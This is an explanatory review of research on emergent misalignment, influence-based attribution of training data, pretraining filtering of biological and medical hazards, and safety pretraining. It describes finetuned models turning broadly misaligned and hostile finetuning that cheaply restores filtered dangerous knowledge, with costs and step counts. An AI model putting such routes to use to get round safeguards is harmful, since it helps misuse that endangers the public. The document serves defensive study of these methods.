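Emergent misalignment is another case where narrow data have broad effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues finetuned models on insecure code and found that they gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes this from a jailbreak because the model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help. Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, in three model families.

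The broad misalignment seems to come from the content of the examples and not merely from the extra training. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which harmless versions of the same datasets had no comparable effect. Context also matters, since Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment when the training prompts said the insecure code was for educational purposes.

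One explanation is that the model already learned to represent malicious characters during pretraining. Strengthening that representation may be an easy way to fit the bad examples, and the model then behaves like such a character elsewhere. This resembles Jain and colleagues' finding that finetuning builds on abilities already present. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) offers some support. The model's activations on particular questions before the narrow finetuning predicted how misaligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. This evidence is correlational and does not show that the activations represent a malicious character.

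### Which bad advice does the damage?

Emergent misalignment is a good test for attribution because the bad examples and the resulting behaviour can be about different subjects. Paulo and colleagues finetuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong advice about careers, and ran similar experiments with advice about cars and education. They asked each model 44 questions unrelated to its training advice, ten times each. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 9, and answers below 3 counted as misaligned. More than 95% of answers were aligned before finetuning, but about 45% were misaligned after finetuning on the career advice.

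The researchers ranked the training examples by their influence on this misalignment, removed a fifth of them and retrained. They repeated each experiment 12 times with different random seeds and data orders.

| Fifth of the career advice removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Chosen at random | almost unchanged |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
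| Most harmful, according to a safety classifier | no significant change |
| Least harmful, according to the classifier | about 47% |

These results show that the scores contain information that a harmfulness classifier misses. But removing the worst fifth of the examples still left a badly misaligned model. Training on a well-chosen 5% of the examples produced misalignment of up to 60%, and training on the least influential 5% still produced about 20%, so low influence does not mean that an example is safe.

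The scores also partly reflect how well each example teaches the narrow task. When the researchers trained on only the least influential fifth, the share of bad answers about careers fell from about 95% to just under 80%. They looked for other features that could explain the ranking and found that influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong. Selecting examples by these features worked less well than selecting them by influence score, so the cause is still unclear.

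A developer also can't simply reuse a list of dangerous examples from another model. For the advice about cars, most correlations between different models' rankings were between 0.3 and 0.6. For careers and education, some were negative. Rankings from two runs of the same model with different seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation can't explain most of the disagreement between models. Filtering OLMo's data with other models' scores still helped, but generally less than using OLMo's own.

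### Tracing a concept instead of an answer

Standard influence functions start from particular answers, and the wording of those answers can distort the results. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give an example in which a finetuned model advises someone to take violent revenge and incidentally mentions identity checks and speech laws. When they grouped the influential training data by topic, standard influence functions pointed to legal terms, tax relief and food.

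Their method replaces the answer with a concept. It starts from a direction **v** in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil", which researchers can find with a linear probe. The behaviour in the influence formula then becomes the strength of that trait on a test input *x*:

f(θ) = **v** · a(x, θ)

Here a(x, θ) stands for the activations at one layer, and the rest of the calculation stays the same. For the revenge answer, the training data found this way was about slavery, conspiracy theories and criminality, and nearly all of it came from the deliberately bad half of the dataset.

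Kowal and colleagues also show that two much cheaper probe-based scores are rough approximations to this method. Both leave out the Hessian. The projection difference compares the activations on the training answer *y* with those on the answer *y′* that the model would have given anyway:

projection difference = **v** · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

The vector filter drops the second term and scores an example by **v** · a(x, y). It is faster because the model doesn't have to generate its own answers, but it can give a high score to an example that would teach the model nothing new. On 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, the projection difference 142 seconds and Concept Influence 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to prepare the inverse Hessian.

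The researchers tested all of these methods on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad, and retrained after filtering. Concept Influence was best at separating the bad examples from the harmless ones. The methods that needed less compute did well when the bad training data resembled the test questions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely when the data looked different, such as mathematics problems containing mistakes. This is a serious limitation because unexpected generalisation makes emergent misalignment hard to catch.

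The methods that need less compute looked better on real data. Kowal and colleagues finetuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a public collection of volunteer-written conversations, 2–3% of which are toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The result is encouraging, though the harm was small even without filtering and a language model did the grading. Paulo and colleagues mention a study by Xiao and Aranguri that also reduced misalignment by filtering realistic post-training data with probe-based attribution.

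### Does it help to act on the scores?

Paulo's and Kowal's teams, which share some members, both found that filtering by influence works. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which examples chosen by influence often did little better than random ones. Luo and Wang's team suspected that the examples were well chosen, but that deleting or repeating them was a weak way to use them.

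To test this, they finetuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and traced abstention, the tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They took 2.5% of the finetuning data from each end of the influence ranking and either deleted these examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their answers while keeping the questions. Deleting and doubling had weak, unstable effects and sometimes changed abstention in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers as abstentions consistently increased abstention, and by more than rewriting random examples did.

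They then repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. The table shows some of the results. "Helpful" examples are those that influence functions predict will strengthen refusal, and "harmful" examples are those predicted to weaken it. Higher scores are better on all three benchmarks.

| Change to the selected examples | Selection | WildJailbreak, harmful requests | HarmBench | XSTest |
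|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Delete | Harmful | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.516 |
| Delete | Random | 0.763 | 0.806 | 0.600 |
| Double the weight | Helpful | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
| Double the weight | Random | 0.793 | 0.853 | 0.524 |
| Rewrite as refusals | Helpful | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite as refusals | Random | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
| Rewrite to comply | Helpful | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.252 |
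| Rewrite to comply | Random | 0.346 | 0.631 | 0.444 |

Deleting the "harmful" examples and doubling the "helpful" ones each slightly lowered the model's scores on the two sets of harmful requests, though both changes should have made it safer. Rewriting "helpful" examples as refusals raised these scores but halved the score on XSTest, which checks for refusals of harmless requests. Luo and colleagues attribute this to over-refusal, but that can't fully explain the drop, because the XSTest score fell just as far when they rewrote the same examples to comply.

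The rewriting results show that influence scores can find examples with a strong connection to a behaviour, but they don't show that the formula's predictions are accurate. Influence functions predict what happens when the weight of an example changes slightly, and rewriting the example is a different intervention. Another reason for caution is that refusal and abstention are unusually easy to rewrite, since almost any question can have "I can't answer that" as its answer.

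Luo and colleagues recalculated the scores to check what rewriting had changed. Examples that had appeared to weaken abstention now appeared to strengthen it. They confirmed the shift with Bayesian influence functions, which do not use the Hessian. These sample many sets of weights close to the trained ones and measure whether an example's loss tends to fall when the behaviour gets stronger. Rewritten answers scored higher than the originals throughout training.

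They also tried choosing examples with a probe for unanswerable questions, much as the vector filter does. This worked about as well as influence when they rewrote answers to discourage abstention, but considerably worse when they rewrote them to encourage it. Many of the examples the probe picked probably already contained abstentions, which left little to improve.

The disagreement about deletion may be due to differences in the data. Paulo's and Kowal's teams removed large fractions of datasets in which at least half of the examples were bad. Luo and colleagues deleted 2.5% of a broad dataset, where many other examples could presumably teach the same behaviour. If so, deletion should work best when a behaviour has few sources, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

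### How far the methods agree

A developer also has to choose an attribution method, and different methods can identify different training examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods across 35 finetuned models. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal activations, separate text-embedding models or word overlap.

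For each pair of methods, the researchers measured how well the full rankings correlated and how accurately one method's scores predicted which of two documents the other ranked higher, where guessing gives 50%. This accuracy was consistently above 75% only within families. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between methods based on shared words and methods based on embeddings. The full rankings correlated weakly across families and often modestly within them. Even simple gradient similarity and the Hessian-based method produced almost uncorrelated rankings, although each predicted quite well which of two documents the other ranked higher.

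Schoenegger and Roth suggest that the families capture different kinds of influence and that combining them might give a fuller picture. They may be right, but disagreement alone doesn't show that every method measures something real. Their study deliberately did not test which rankings predict the effect of changing the data. In the examples they inspected, word matching often responded to repeated prompt templates, which suggests that some of the disagreement is error.

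Influential examples are therefore best treated as possible causes until someone tests them by retraining the model without them. Such retraining is practical for a small finetuning dataset but rarely for a pretraining corpus, so developers who want to keep a model from learning a capability in pretraining usually filter the text by subject.

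## Filtering dangerous material out of the training data

Filtering means removing text on a dangerous subject from the corpus before pretraining, so that the model never learns from it. According to Rathi and Radford, most frontier laboratories do some filtering. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who had mentioned it by 2025 explained precisely what they removed, how much, how, or with what effect. The public evidence comes mainly from research models, which are much smaller than commercial ones.

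### Defining the target and labelling examples

A filter needs a definition of what to remove. O'Brien and colleagues took theirs from the makers of the WMDP benchmark, who had collected 24,453 papers related to biological threats and 66,360 on general biology. They therefore did not have to decide where legitimate virology ends, a decision they concede is hard for any real product. The hazardous papers include the ones WMDP's questions were based on, so a filter built on them should do especially well on WMDP, and perhaps less well on dangerous material that the benchmark's makers did not think of.

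The next step is to label samples so that a classifier can learn to recognise hazardous text. Scientific papers are poor training material because the same knowledge can appear online as a lecture transcript, news article or exam question. O'Brien and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite their hazardous papers in these forms. They also had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, label about 75,000 web documents. This brought the total to 198,184 labelled documents.

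In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they made their own test documents by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ordinary science questions and a version trained only to be helpful answer WMDP questions. This was quick, but these documents may not look much like real web pages.

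### The keyword pass

O'Brien and colleagues' main corpus had about 410 million documents, so they wanted to avoid running a classifier on all of them. They began with a keyword search, which needs only ordinary processors. To build the keyword list, they used Llama 3.3 70B to extract technical terms from 15,231 of the hazardous papers and check that each term was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if hazardous papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled biology papers. The final list had 6,178 terms, and they flagged any document containing two or more of them as suspicious. Almost 92% of the corpus passed without further review.

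Two numbers describe how well such a filter works:

recall = hazardous documents caught / all hazardous documents

precision = hazardous documents caught / all documents caught

The keyword list flagged 98% of the hazardous documents in the researchers' test set (its recall), but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous (its precision). More than a third of the test documents were hazardous. The share is much smaller on the web, so precision there is probably even lower.

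Rarity matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 1% of a million documents are hazardous, and that a filter has 98% recall but also flags 7.5% of harmless documents:

- hazardous documents caught: 0.98 × 10,000 = 9,800
- hazardous documents missed: 10,000 − 9,800 = 200
- harmless documents discarded: 0.075 × 990,000 = 74,250
- precision: 9,800 / (9,800 + 74,250) ≈ 12%

The filter has a low error rate on each kind of document, yet 88% of the documents it removes are harmless. If only 0.1% of the documents were hazardous, precision (the share of removed documents that are hazardous) would fall to about 1.3%. At the original rates, the filter would remove about 30 million harmless documents from a corpus of 410 million and leave 82,000 hazardous ones in.

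### The classifier and its threshold

A developer can reduce this waste by sending suspicious documents to a classifier instead of deleting them all. In the invented example, the classifier would process only 84,050 documents. If it flagged 95% of the hazardous ones and 10% of the harmless ones, the pipeline would remove 9,310 hazardous documents and 7,425 harmless ones, raising precision from 12% to 56%. But it would also leave 690 hazardous documents in the corpus, up from 200.

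O'Brien and colleagues finetuned ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that reads text in both directions, on their labelled documents. It splits a long document into chunks and estimates the probability that each is hazardous. If any chunk scores above a threshold, the filter removes the whole document.

They set this threshold at 0.0105, so they removed any document containing a chunk with more than about a 1% chance of being hazardous. This filtered out about 5% of the documents in the final stage of training, which uses extra scientific and instructional text. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed about 2%. The right setting depends on whether the developer is more worried about leaving hazardous text in or about losing harmless text.

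Chen and colleagues found that a classifier's test score can be a poor guide to how well it filters. They compared several methods, including keyword matching and a "canary" model trained on hazardous text, which flags a document if it predicts the text much better than an ordinary model does. They scored most of the methods by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

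The best classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of the forbidden content, which scored 0.96. A much smaller finetuned model scored 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers tried running the small model first and Claude second. This two-stage filter did not reduce the trained model's hazardous knowledge, and the model's score on the hazardous questions rose slightly. The researchers suspect that real documents differed too much from the generated ones. In the end they used the small model alone.

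They also read samples of the flagged text and found that it was the kind of material they wanted to remove. This suggests that the filter has good precision, but it doesn't measure recall, because reading flagged documents can't show which ones the filter missed.

### Replacing what the filter removed

Filtering shrinks the corpus, and a model trained on less text could do worse for that reason alone. Chen and colleagues started from a larger pool of documents so that the filtered and unfiltered sets were the same size. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the remaining data. In one version, they also replaced the documents removed from the final stage with ones that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept the amount of scientific text roughly constant.

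A common objection to filtering is that it skews the remaining data. Matching the amount of text does not solve this, because the harmless documents that a filter discards are not a random sample. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list includes "microcephaly", "inactivated vaccine" and the name of an HIV drug, so the keyword pass alone could remove pages about birth defects, vaccination and HIV treatment.

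In 2022, OpenAI filtered sexual and violent pictures out of the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2. The filter removed more pictures of women than of men, and the model trained on the filtered data drew men even more often than before when asked for a chief executive. OpenAI reduced the imbalance by giving the remaining pictures different weights in training.

The same could happen with text, but there is less evidence. Stranisci and Hardmeier, in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, point to a lack of research on how harm filters affect groups vulnerable to discrimination. Standard benchmarks would probably miss such effects, since few include questions about any one group or illness. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may change a model in ways their benchmarks do not capture.

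### Training on the filtered text

The last step is to pretrain a model on the filtered corpus. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their models on 550 billion tokens, which took about five days on 128 H100 graphics processors. Their most demanding filtering pipeline added only 0.83% to the computation. The larger expense is repeating the pretraining if the filter needs changing. A $476,000 computing contract covered all the pretraining runs in this project, and a frontier model would cost far more.

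The researchers trained one unfiltered model and several filtered ones, using different filters in the main and final stages of training. The table gives their scores on the two stricter versions of WMDP's biology questions, where random guessing would score 25%. The last column averages scores on four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

| Filter in the main stage | Filter in the final stage | Multiple choice | Each answer scored separately | General ability |
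|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

Filtering brought the models' scores down to about chance when they could not compare the answer options. On the multiple-choice questions, about half of the above-chance score remained even in the best case. Some of the remaining score may come from skill at guessing, which the stricter questions reduce but may not rule out.

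The small differences between filters are hard to interpret. Some filtered models have higher general scores, mostly because of one reading test, LAMBADA, on which scores ranged from 47% to 54%. This is not enough to show that filtering improves general ability, but none of the filters appears to have damaged it.

A filter could also lower the score by removing exam-style questions, leaving the model with too little training on the format. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered and a filtered model further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples. Both improved by about two percentage points on the hazardous questions, so the gap between them hardly changed. This is good evidence that the filtered model had learned less of the hazardous material.

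### Ten thousand steps of hostile finetuning

O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge with the 10,000-step attack, which made two passes through the hazardous papers (305 million tokens). They ran it four times, updating all the weights in two runs and a small set of added weights in the other two. The filtered models resisted throughout, whereas earlier defences had generally failed within a few hundred steps. Finetuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking, had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

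Other attacks gave mixed results. Adjusting the model's activations worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but not when the model had to judge each answer separately. The researchers suspect that the adjustments improved the model's rules for guessing. Showing 16 solved examples raised a filtered model's score more than a circuit-broken model's. A filtered model can still use hazardous information in its prompt.

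The researchers doubt that 10,000 steps of finetuning is a high barrier. Anyone who can run 100 steps already has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands. They argue that getting the data may be harder, since making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. But this figure includes the cost of writing the test questions, which an attacker does not need. The papers in the datasets came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, so collecting similar ones may cost much less. Genuine instructions for a weapon would presumably be much harder to find.

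They also tried adding false documents about biological threats to the training data, but this did no better than filtering alone.

### Anthropic's filter

Chen and colleagues' result is easy to misread. They pretrained pairs of models with and without filtering and report that the filter reduced hazardous capability by 33%. At their chosen threshold, accuracy on the hazardous WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop of only 2.9 percentage points. The 33% refers to the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would give:

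(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Two thirds of the above-chance score therefore remained after filtering. The unfiltered model's score was not far above chance, so small errors have a large effect on the estimated reduction. Each accuracy has a margin of 0.4 points. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the difference is about 0.6 points, so the reduction in the above-chance score could easily be anywhere from a quarter to two fifths.

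Chen and colleagues found no significant loss at this threshold in general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics, or ordinary chemistry and biology, though the mathematics results were noisy. The experiment suggests that a classifier that needs little compute can remove some hazardous knowledge without obvious damage to the model's other abilities. They did not test whether finetuning would restore that knowledge.

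O'Brien's team may have found a larger effect because they removed more than 8% of the main corpus, often based on two keywords, and tested only biology. Anthropic's filter covered four kinds of weapon and used a threshold of 0.939, which suggests that it removed text more selectively. However, the two thresholds are not directly comparable, because different classifiers can scale their scores differently. The models and questions also differed, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap comes from the filters.

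### Filtering single tokens

A document filter keeps or discards a whole page, even if only one paragraph is dangerous. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens, aiming to remove medicine while keeping biology, a closely related subject. They compared two methods, neither of which trains the model to predict medical tokens. Loss masking leaves those tokens in the model's input, while removal replaces each one with a placeholder.

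Loss masking leaves sentences intact, which should help the model learn from the rest of each sentence. But the model may still learn something about medical words because they remain in its input. Removing the words prevents this but leaves the sentences incomplete.

Labelling tokens by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many separate features. Language models described each feature and picked out the medical ones, and the researchers kept 600 of these. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of the 600. Neighbouring tokens also counted if they activated at least one, so that the filter would catch "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

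This procedure was too slow for the whole corpus, so Rathi and Radford used it to label a sample, then trained a classifier on top of two small models, one reading forwards and the other backwards. Reading in both directions helps because a word like "virus" may refer to biology or to computers, and the clue may come later in the sentence. The final classifier had an F1 score of 0.89 on web text. This imperfect filter was still effective, though random labelling errors weakened it considerably.

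To compare token and document filtering, they trained 521-million-parameter models on corpora with 3% to 50% of the tokens removed. At the same loss on medical text, the token-filtered models predicted biology text better than the document-filtered ones. One would expect this if biology documents often contain a few medical sentences.

They then trained models of increasing size, up to 1.8 billion parameters, and found that both kinds of filtering became more effective. For the largest model, token removal produced a 7,000-fold compute slowdown on medical text, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. The 7,000-fold figure depends on extrapolation, but the gap is so large that token removal is probably still much more effective.

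Question-answering tests gave similar results. After token filtering, the largest models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost a little accuracy on biology, with no visible loss in other subjects. Their written answers to common health questions were also much worse, and one model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The paper reports a tenfold fall in correct answers in one place and a fall of up to twentyfold in another.

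The relearning results are less flattering to document filtering. Rathi and Radford finetuned each model on medical papers until it matched an unfiltered one. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the number of tokens needed, relative to the finetuning-based unlearning method RMU, was:

- about 1.5 times as many after document filtering
- about 3 times as many after loss masking
- about 13 times as many after token removal

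O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering whole documents outperformed finetuning-based defences by more than a factor of ten, but in Rathi and Radford's experiments the same general approach did so by only a factor of 1.5. One possible reason is that Rathi and Radford set their document classifier to balance precision and recall, whereas O'Brien's team deliberately removed too much. Medicine is also a much broader subject than biological threats, and some of it may survive in documents about other things. The protection from document filtering therefore seems to range from weak to fairly strong.

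### Can a filtered model learn to refuse?

Another objection is that a model needs to know about dangerous things to refuse to help with them, and there is some evidence for this. Several teams have found that models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognising toxicity and harder to train to respond well to it. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for harmful content in general. These did not consistently resist hostile finetuning better than models trained on unfiltered text.

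Rathi and Radford tested the objection for medicine. They took chat-trained models with 1.8 billion parameters and taught them to refuse health questions while answering ordinary ones. They then tested the models on new questions of both kinds, repeating the experiment with three random seeds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model.

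This result answers the objection for token removal but not for filtering whole documents, which is what O'Brien's team and Anthropic both did. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions, so it had not learned to tell them apart.

Rathi and Radford propose that a model trained with token removal finds medical words unfamiliar, which makes them easy to recognise. A toxic sentence is harder to recognise because it consists mostly of ordinary words, and the model has to understand how they combine. If this is right, filtering would help a developer make a model refuse an entire subject, but would be poorly suited to refusing only some topics within it. The researchers found some support for this, as their filtered models could still recognise medical text but were worse than an unfiltered one at distinguishing neurology from infectious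 disease.

O'Brien and colleagues draw a similar distinction between knowledge and tendencies. A fact about a particular virus may appear in only a few documents, so a filter can keep it out. A model can insult someone without any special knowledge, and it may behave better if it has learned what insults are. They present this as speculation, but it fits the results so far.

### Protein models

Filtering is also a common safeguard for biological models, which learn from proteins or DNA instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids. A protein language model treats each amino acid as a token and learns by predicting hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. Such a model can help predict how a mutation will affect a protein, which is useful for medicine but could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. Developers usually release these models with open weights.

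In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters to test data filtering. The models used the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model. The narrowest of the four filters removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which together made up 4.8% of the database.

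Proteins are easier to sort than web pages because the database already records which organism each one comes from. Filtering made models of every size worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their predictions for other proteins.

Filtering had a larger effect on bigger models, because they learn more about viral proteins when the training data includes them. The models were scored by the rank correlation between their predictions about mutations and laboratory measurements, where 1 means perfect agreement. Going from the smallest to the largest model raised the score on viral proteins by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 with all viral proteins removed. On other proteins, the gains were practically identical with and without filtering.

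But the damage was uneven. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about three quarters of the lost ability to predict viral proteins in the 3-billion-parameter model. They were also the only family where the researchers could be confident of any loss on mutations. The influenza family showed almost none, with a drop of 0.018. Filtering seems to have hurt most where the unfiltered model was good, and ESM-2 models are not very good at viruses in general. An average over all viruses could therefore give a false impression of safety for a particular virus.

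The researchers next finetuned the filtered models on the proteins they had removed. This restored nearly all the lost performance at every model size. The most expensive case, predicting viral proteins with the 3-billion-parameter model, took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 processor and cost $47 to $79. Recovering the ability to predict mutations took about a third as much computation. The models became slightly worse at other proteins, but this loss was much smaller than their gain on viral proteins.

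An attacker might not need the missing proteins to undo some of the filtering's effect. When Maiwald and colleagues finetuned the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory data about non-viral mutations, its score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

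An earlier study found the same weakness in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson (2025) report that finetuning on related viruses restored Evo 2's ability to model a type of virus that had been filtered out of its training data. This took no more than 50 steps and less than an hour on one H100 GPU. In the underlying study, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) write more cautiously that such recovery is rapid "in some cases". Without an unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison, it is also hard to know how much ability the filter removed. Maiwald and colleagues' evidence is stronger because they trained unfiltered models of every size, although they trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

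### Why the language and protein results differ

O'Brien and colleagues describe filtering as resistant to tampering, while Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it is not durable. Much of this disagreement comes from what each team used for comparison. A rough formula for training compute is

compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

For O'Brien's attack, this gives 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million, or about 13 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP here is 10¹⁸ calculations). The protein models needed a similar amount.

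| | Language model (O'Brien and colleagues) | Largest protein model (Maiwald and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 3 billion |
| Finetuning tokens | 305 million | up to about 1.4 billion |
| Finetuning compute | about 13 exaFLOPs | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs |
| Approximate cost of one attack | $50 | $47 to $79 |
| Reported result | Resistance up to this point | Full recovery |

The $50 estimate comes from Maiwald and colleagues, who assume that the attacker already has suitable text. They estimate that undoing the filtering would cost less than $100. They also describe O'Brien's 10,000 steps as enough to recover the lost performance, whereas O'Brien's team claims only that the models resisted up to that point. On either reading, 10,000 steps seems like a lot compared with the few dozen that defeat some other defences, but $50 would probably be a small expense for someone planning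 a biological attack.

There may still be a real difference, since the protein model recovered fully while O'Brien's team reports continued resistance. One plausible reason is that the protein test was closer to the training task. Maiwald and colleagues finetuned their models on viral proteins and then measured how well they predicted other viral proteins, while O'Brien's models had to read scientific papers and then answer questions about specific facts. Many of those facts may appear only once or twice in 305 million tokens, and a model can't work them out from general patterns. Nobody has tested this explanation by running both kinds of task on the same model.

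The availability of data probably matters more in practice. Viral protein sequences are mostly public, in a standard format, and labelled by species, so an attacker can download exactly what the filter removed. But someone trying to restore dangerous knowledge to a language model first has to find the right documents, and may not know which ones they are.

It is also unclear how well filtering will work on larger models. In the protein study, the 3-billion-parameter model needed three to six times as much compute to recover the filtered ability as the 650-million-parameter model, and larger models needed more finetuning text. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed less finetuning in proportion to their pretraining. They warn that models much larger than those they tested might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

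For protein models, Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the data as well as filtering it. Their results give some reason to think this could work. When they removed only some viral families, the model got worse at those families and hardly changed on the others, so it could not make up for the missing data by learning from other viruses. Wei and colleagues' result suggests that the filter should not be too narrow, because data on closely related species was enough to restore what it had removed.

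## Adding, rewriting and labelling training text

Filtering works better against specific facts than against tendencies such as rudeness. To shape a tendency, developers can change what the model learns from unsafe text instead of removing the text. They can label it, rewrite it, or add new text that shows better behaviour. An invented forum post shows what each treatment does:

> My landlord kept my deposit. Wait till yours is out and smash his windows.

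### Labelling text with control tokens

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), the researchers split documents into sentences or lines, gave each segment *x* a score R(x), and put a marker in front of it:

marker = good if R(x) ≥ t, otherwise bad

These markers are control tokens, extra entries in the model's vocabulary that stand for a label instead of a word. The threshold *t* decides how much text counts as bad. After treatment, the post reads:

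> *(marked good)* My landlord kept my deposit. *(marked bad)* Wait till yours is out and smash his windows.

The model trains on both sentences, so it learns what threats look like and which marker they follow. To get clean text, the researchers start each output with the good marker. For toxicity and personal information, they also set the probability of both markers to zero during generation, so the model can't produce a bad marker partway through and continue from it. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that this gave lower toxicity than finetuning in models of around 100 million parameters.

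Maini's team used a different kind of label, which they put only in unsafe text. They inserted a warning tag at random positions, amounting to 5% of the length of the passage:

> My landlord kept my deposit. Wait till yours is out and *(warning tag)* smash his windows.

The tag is useful when the model generates text. An ordinary beam search extends several candidate answers at once and keeps the most probable. The researchers' version, SafeBeam, also calculates how likely the warning tag τ would be as the next token after each candidate *y*:

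risk(y) = P(next token = τ | y)

The method discards the half of the candidates with the highest risk and then picks the most probable of the rest. The model's association between unsafe text and the tag therefore works as a detector. But the rule only compares candidates with each other, so it discards half even if all of them are harmless and keeps half even if all of them are harmful. The rule is also part of the program that runs the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out.

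### Rewriting unsafe text and adding refusals

Maini and colleagues scored web documents for harm from 0 to 5. They used two classifiers and took the higher score, so as to miss as little unsafe text as possible. A language model then rewrote documents with scores of 1 to 3 in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures, producing about 100 billion tokens. The rewritten text is supposed to keep the facts and explain the harm:

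> Some tenants who lose a deposit talk about smashing their landlord's windows. Smashing them is a crime, and someone could be hurt. A court may be able to order the landlord to return the money.

Rewriting can lose facts. In one of the paper's examples, a web page about postcards of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation between a parent and a child. The opening of the new version leaves out the city, the year and the fact that such postcards were popular souvenirs.

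The researchers turned documents with scores of 4 or 5 into refusals, in which an assistant declines a request, gives a reason and, where appropriate, suggests something else:

> A tenant asks an assistant how to smash a landlord's windows without being caught. The assistant says it can't help because someone could be hurt, and offers to help write a letter asking for the deposit.

They also rewrote these conversations as short articles, which they call moral education:

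> Revenge can seem fair to someone who has been cheated. But broken glass may injure people who had no part in the dispute.

### Which part of Safety Pretraining did the work?

Maini's team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on ordinary or treated text. They then finetuned all the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Finally, they finetuned them on school mathematics problems to test whether the models still refused after harmless training. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded at each stage.

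| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After safety finetuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After mathematics finetuning | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

The paper's main result, a fall from 38.8% to 8.4% (8.3% in its charts), comes from the last row. A developer who stopped testing after safety finetuning would have seen almost no difference between the models.

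The researchers also added the treatments one at a time and measured attack success after the mathematics finetuning.

| Training text | Attack success | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 38.8% | – |
| Only the safest text (score 0) | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6% | −10.2 points |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% | −8.5 points |
| Plus moral education | 23.0% | −2.1 points |
| Plus warning tags and SafeBeam | 8.3% | −14.7 points |

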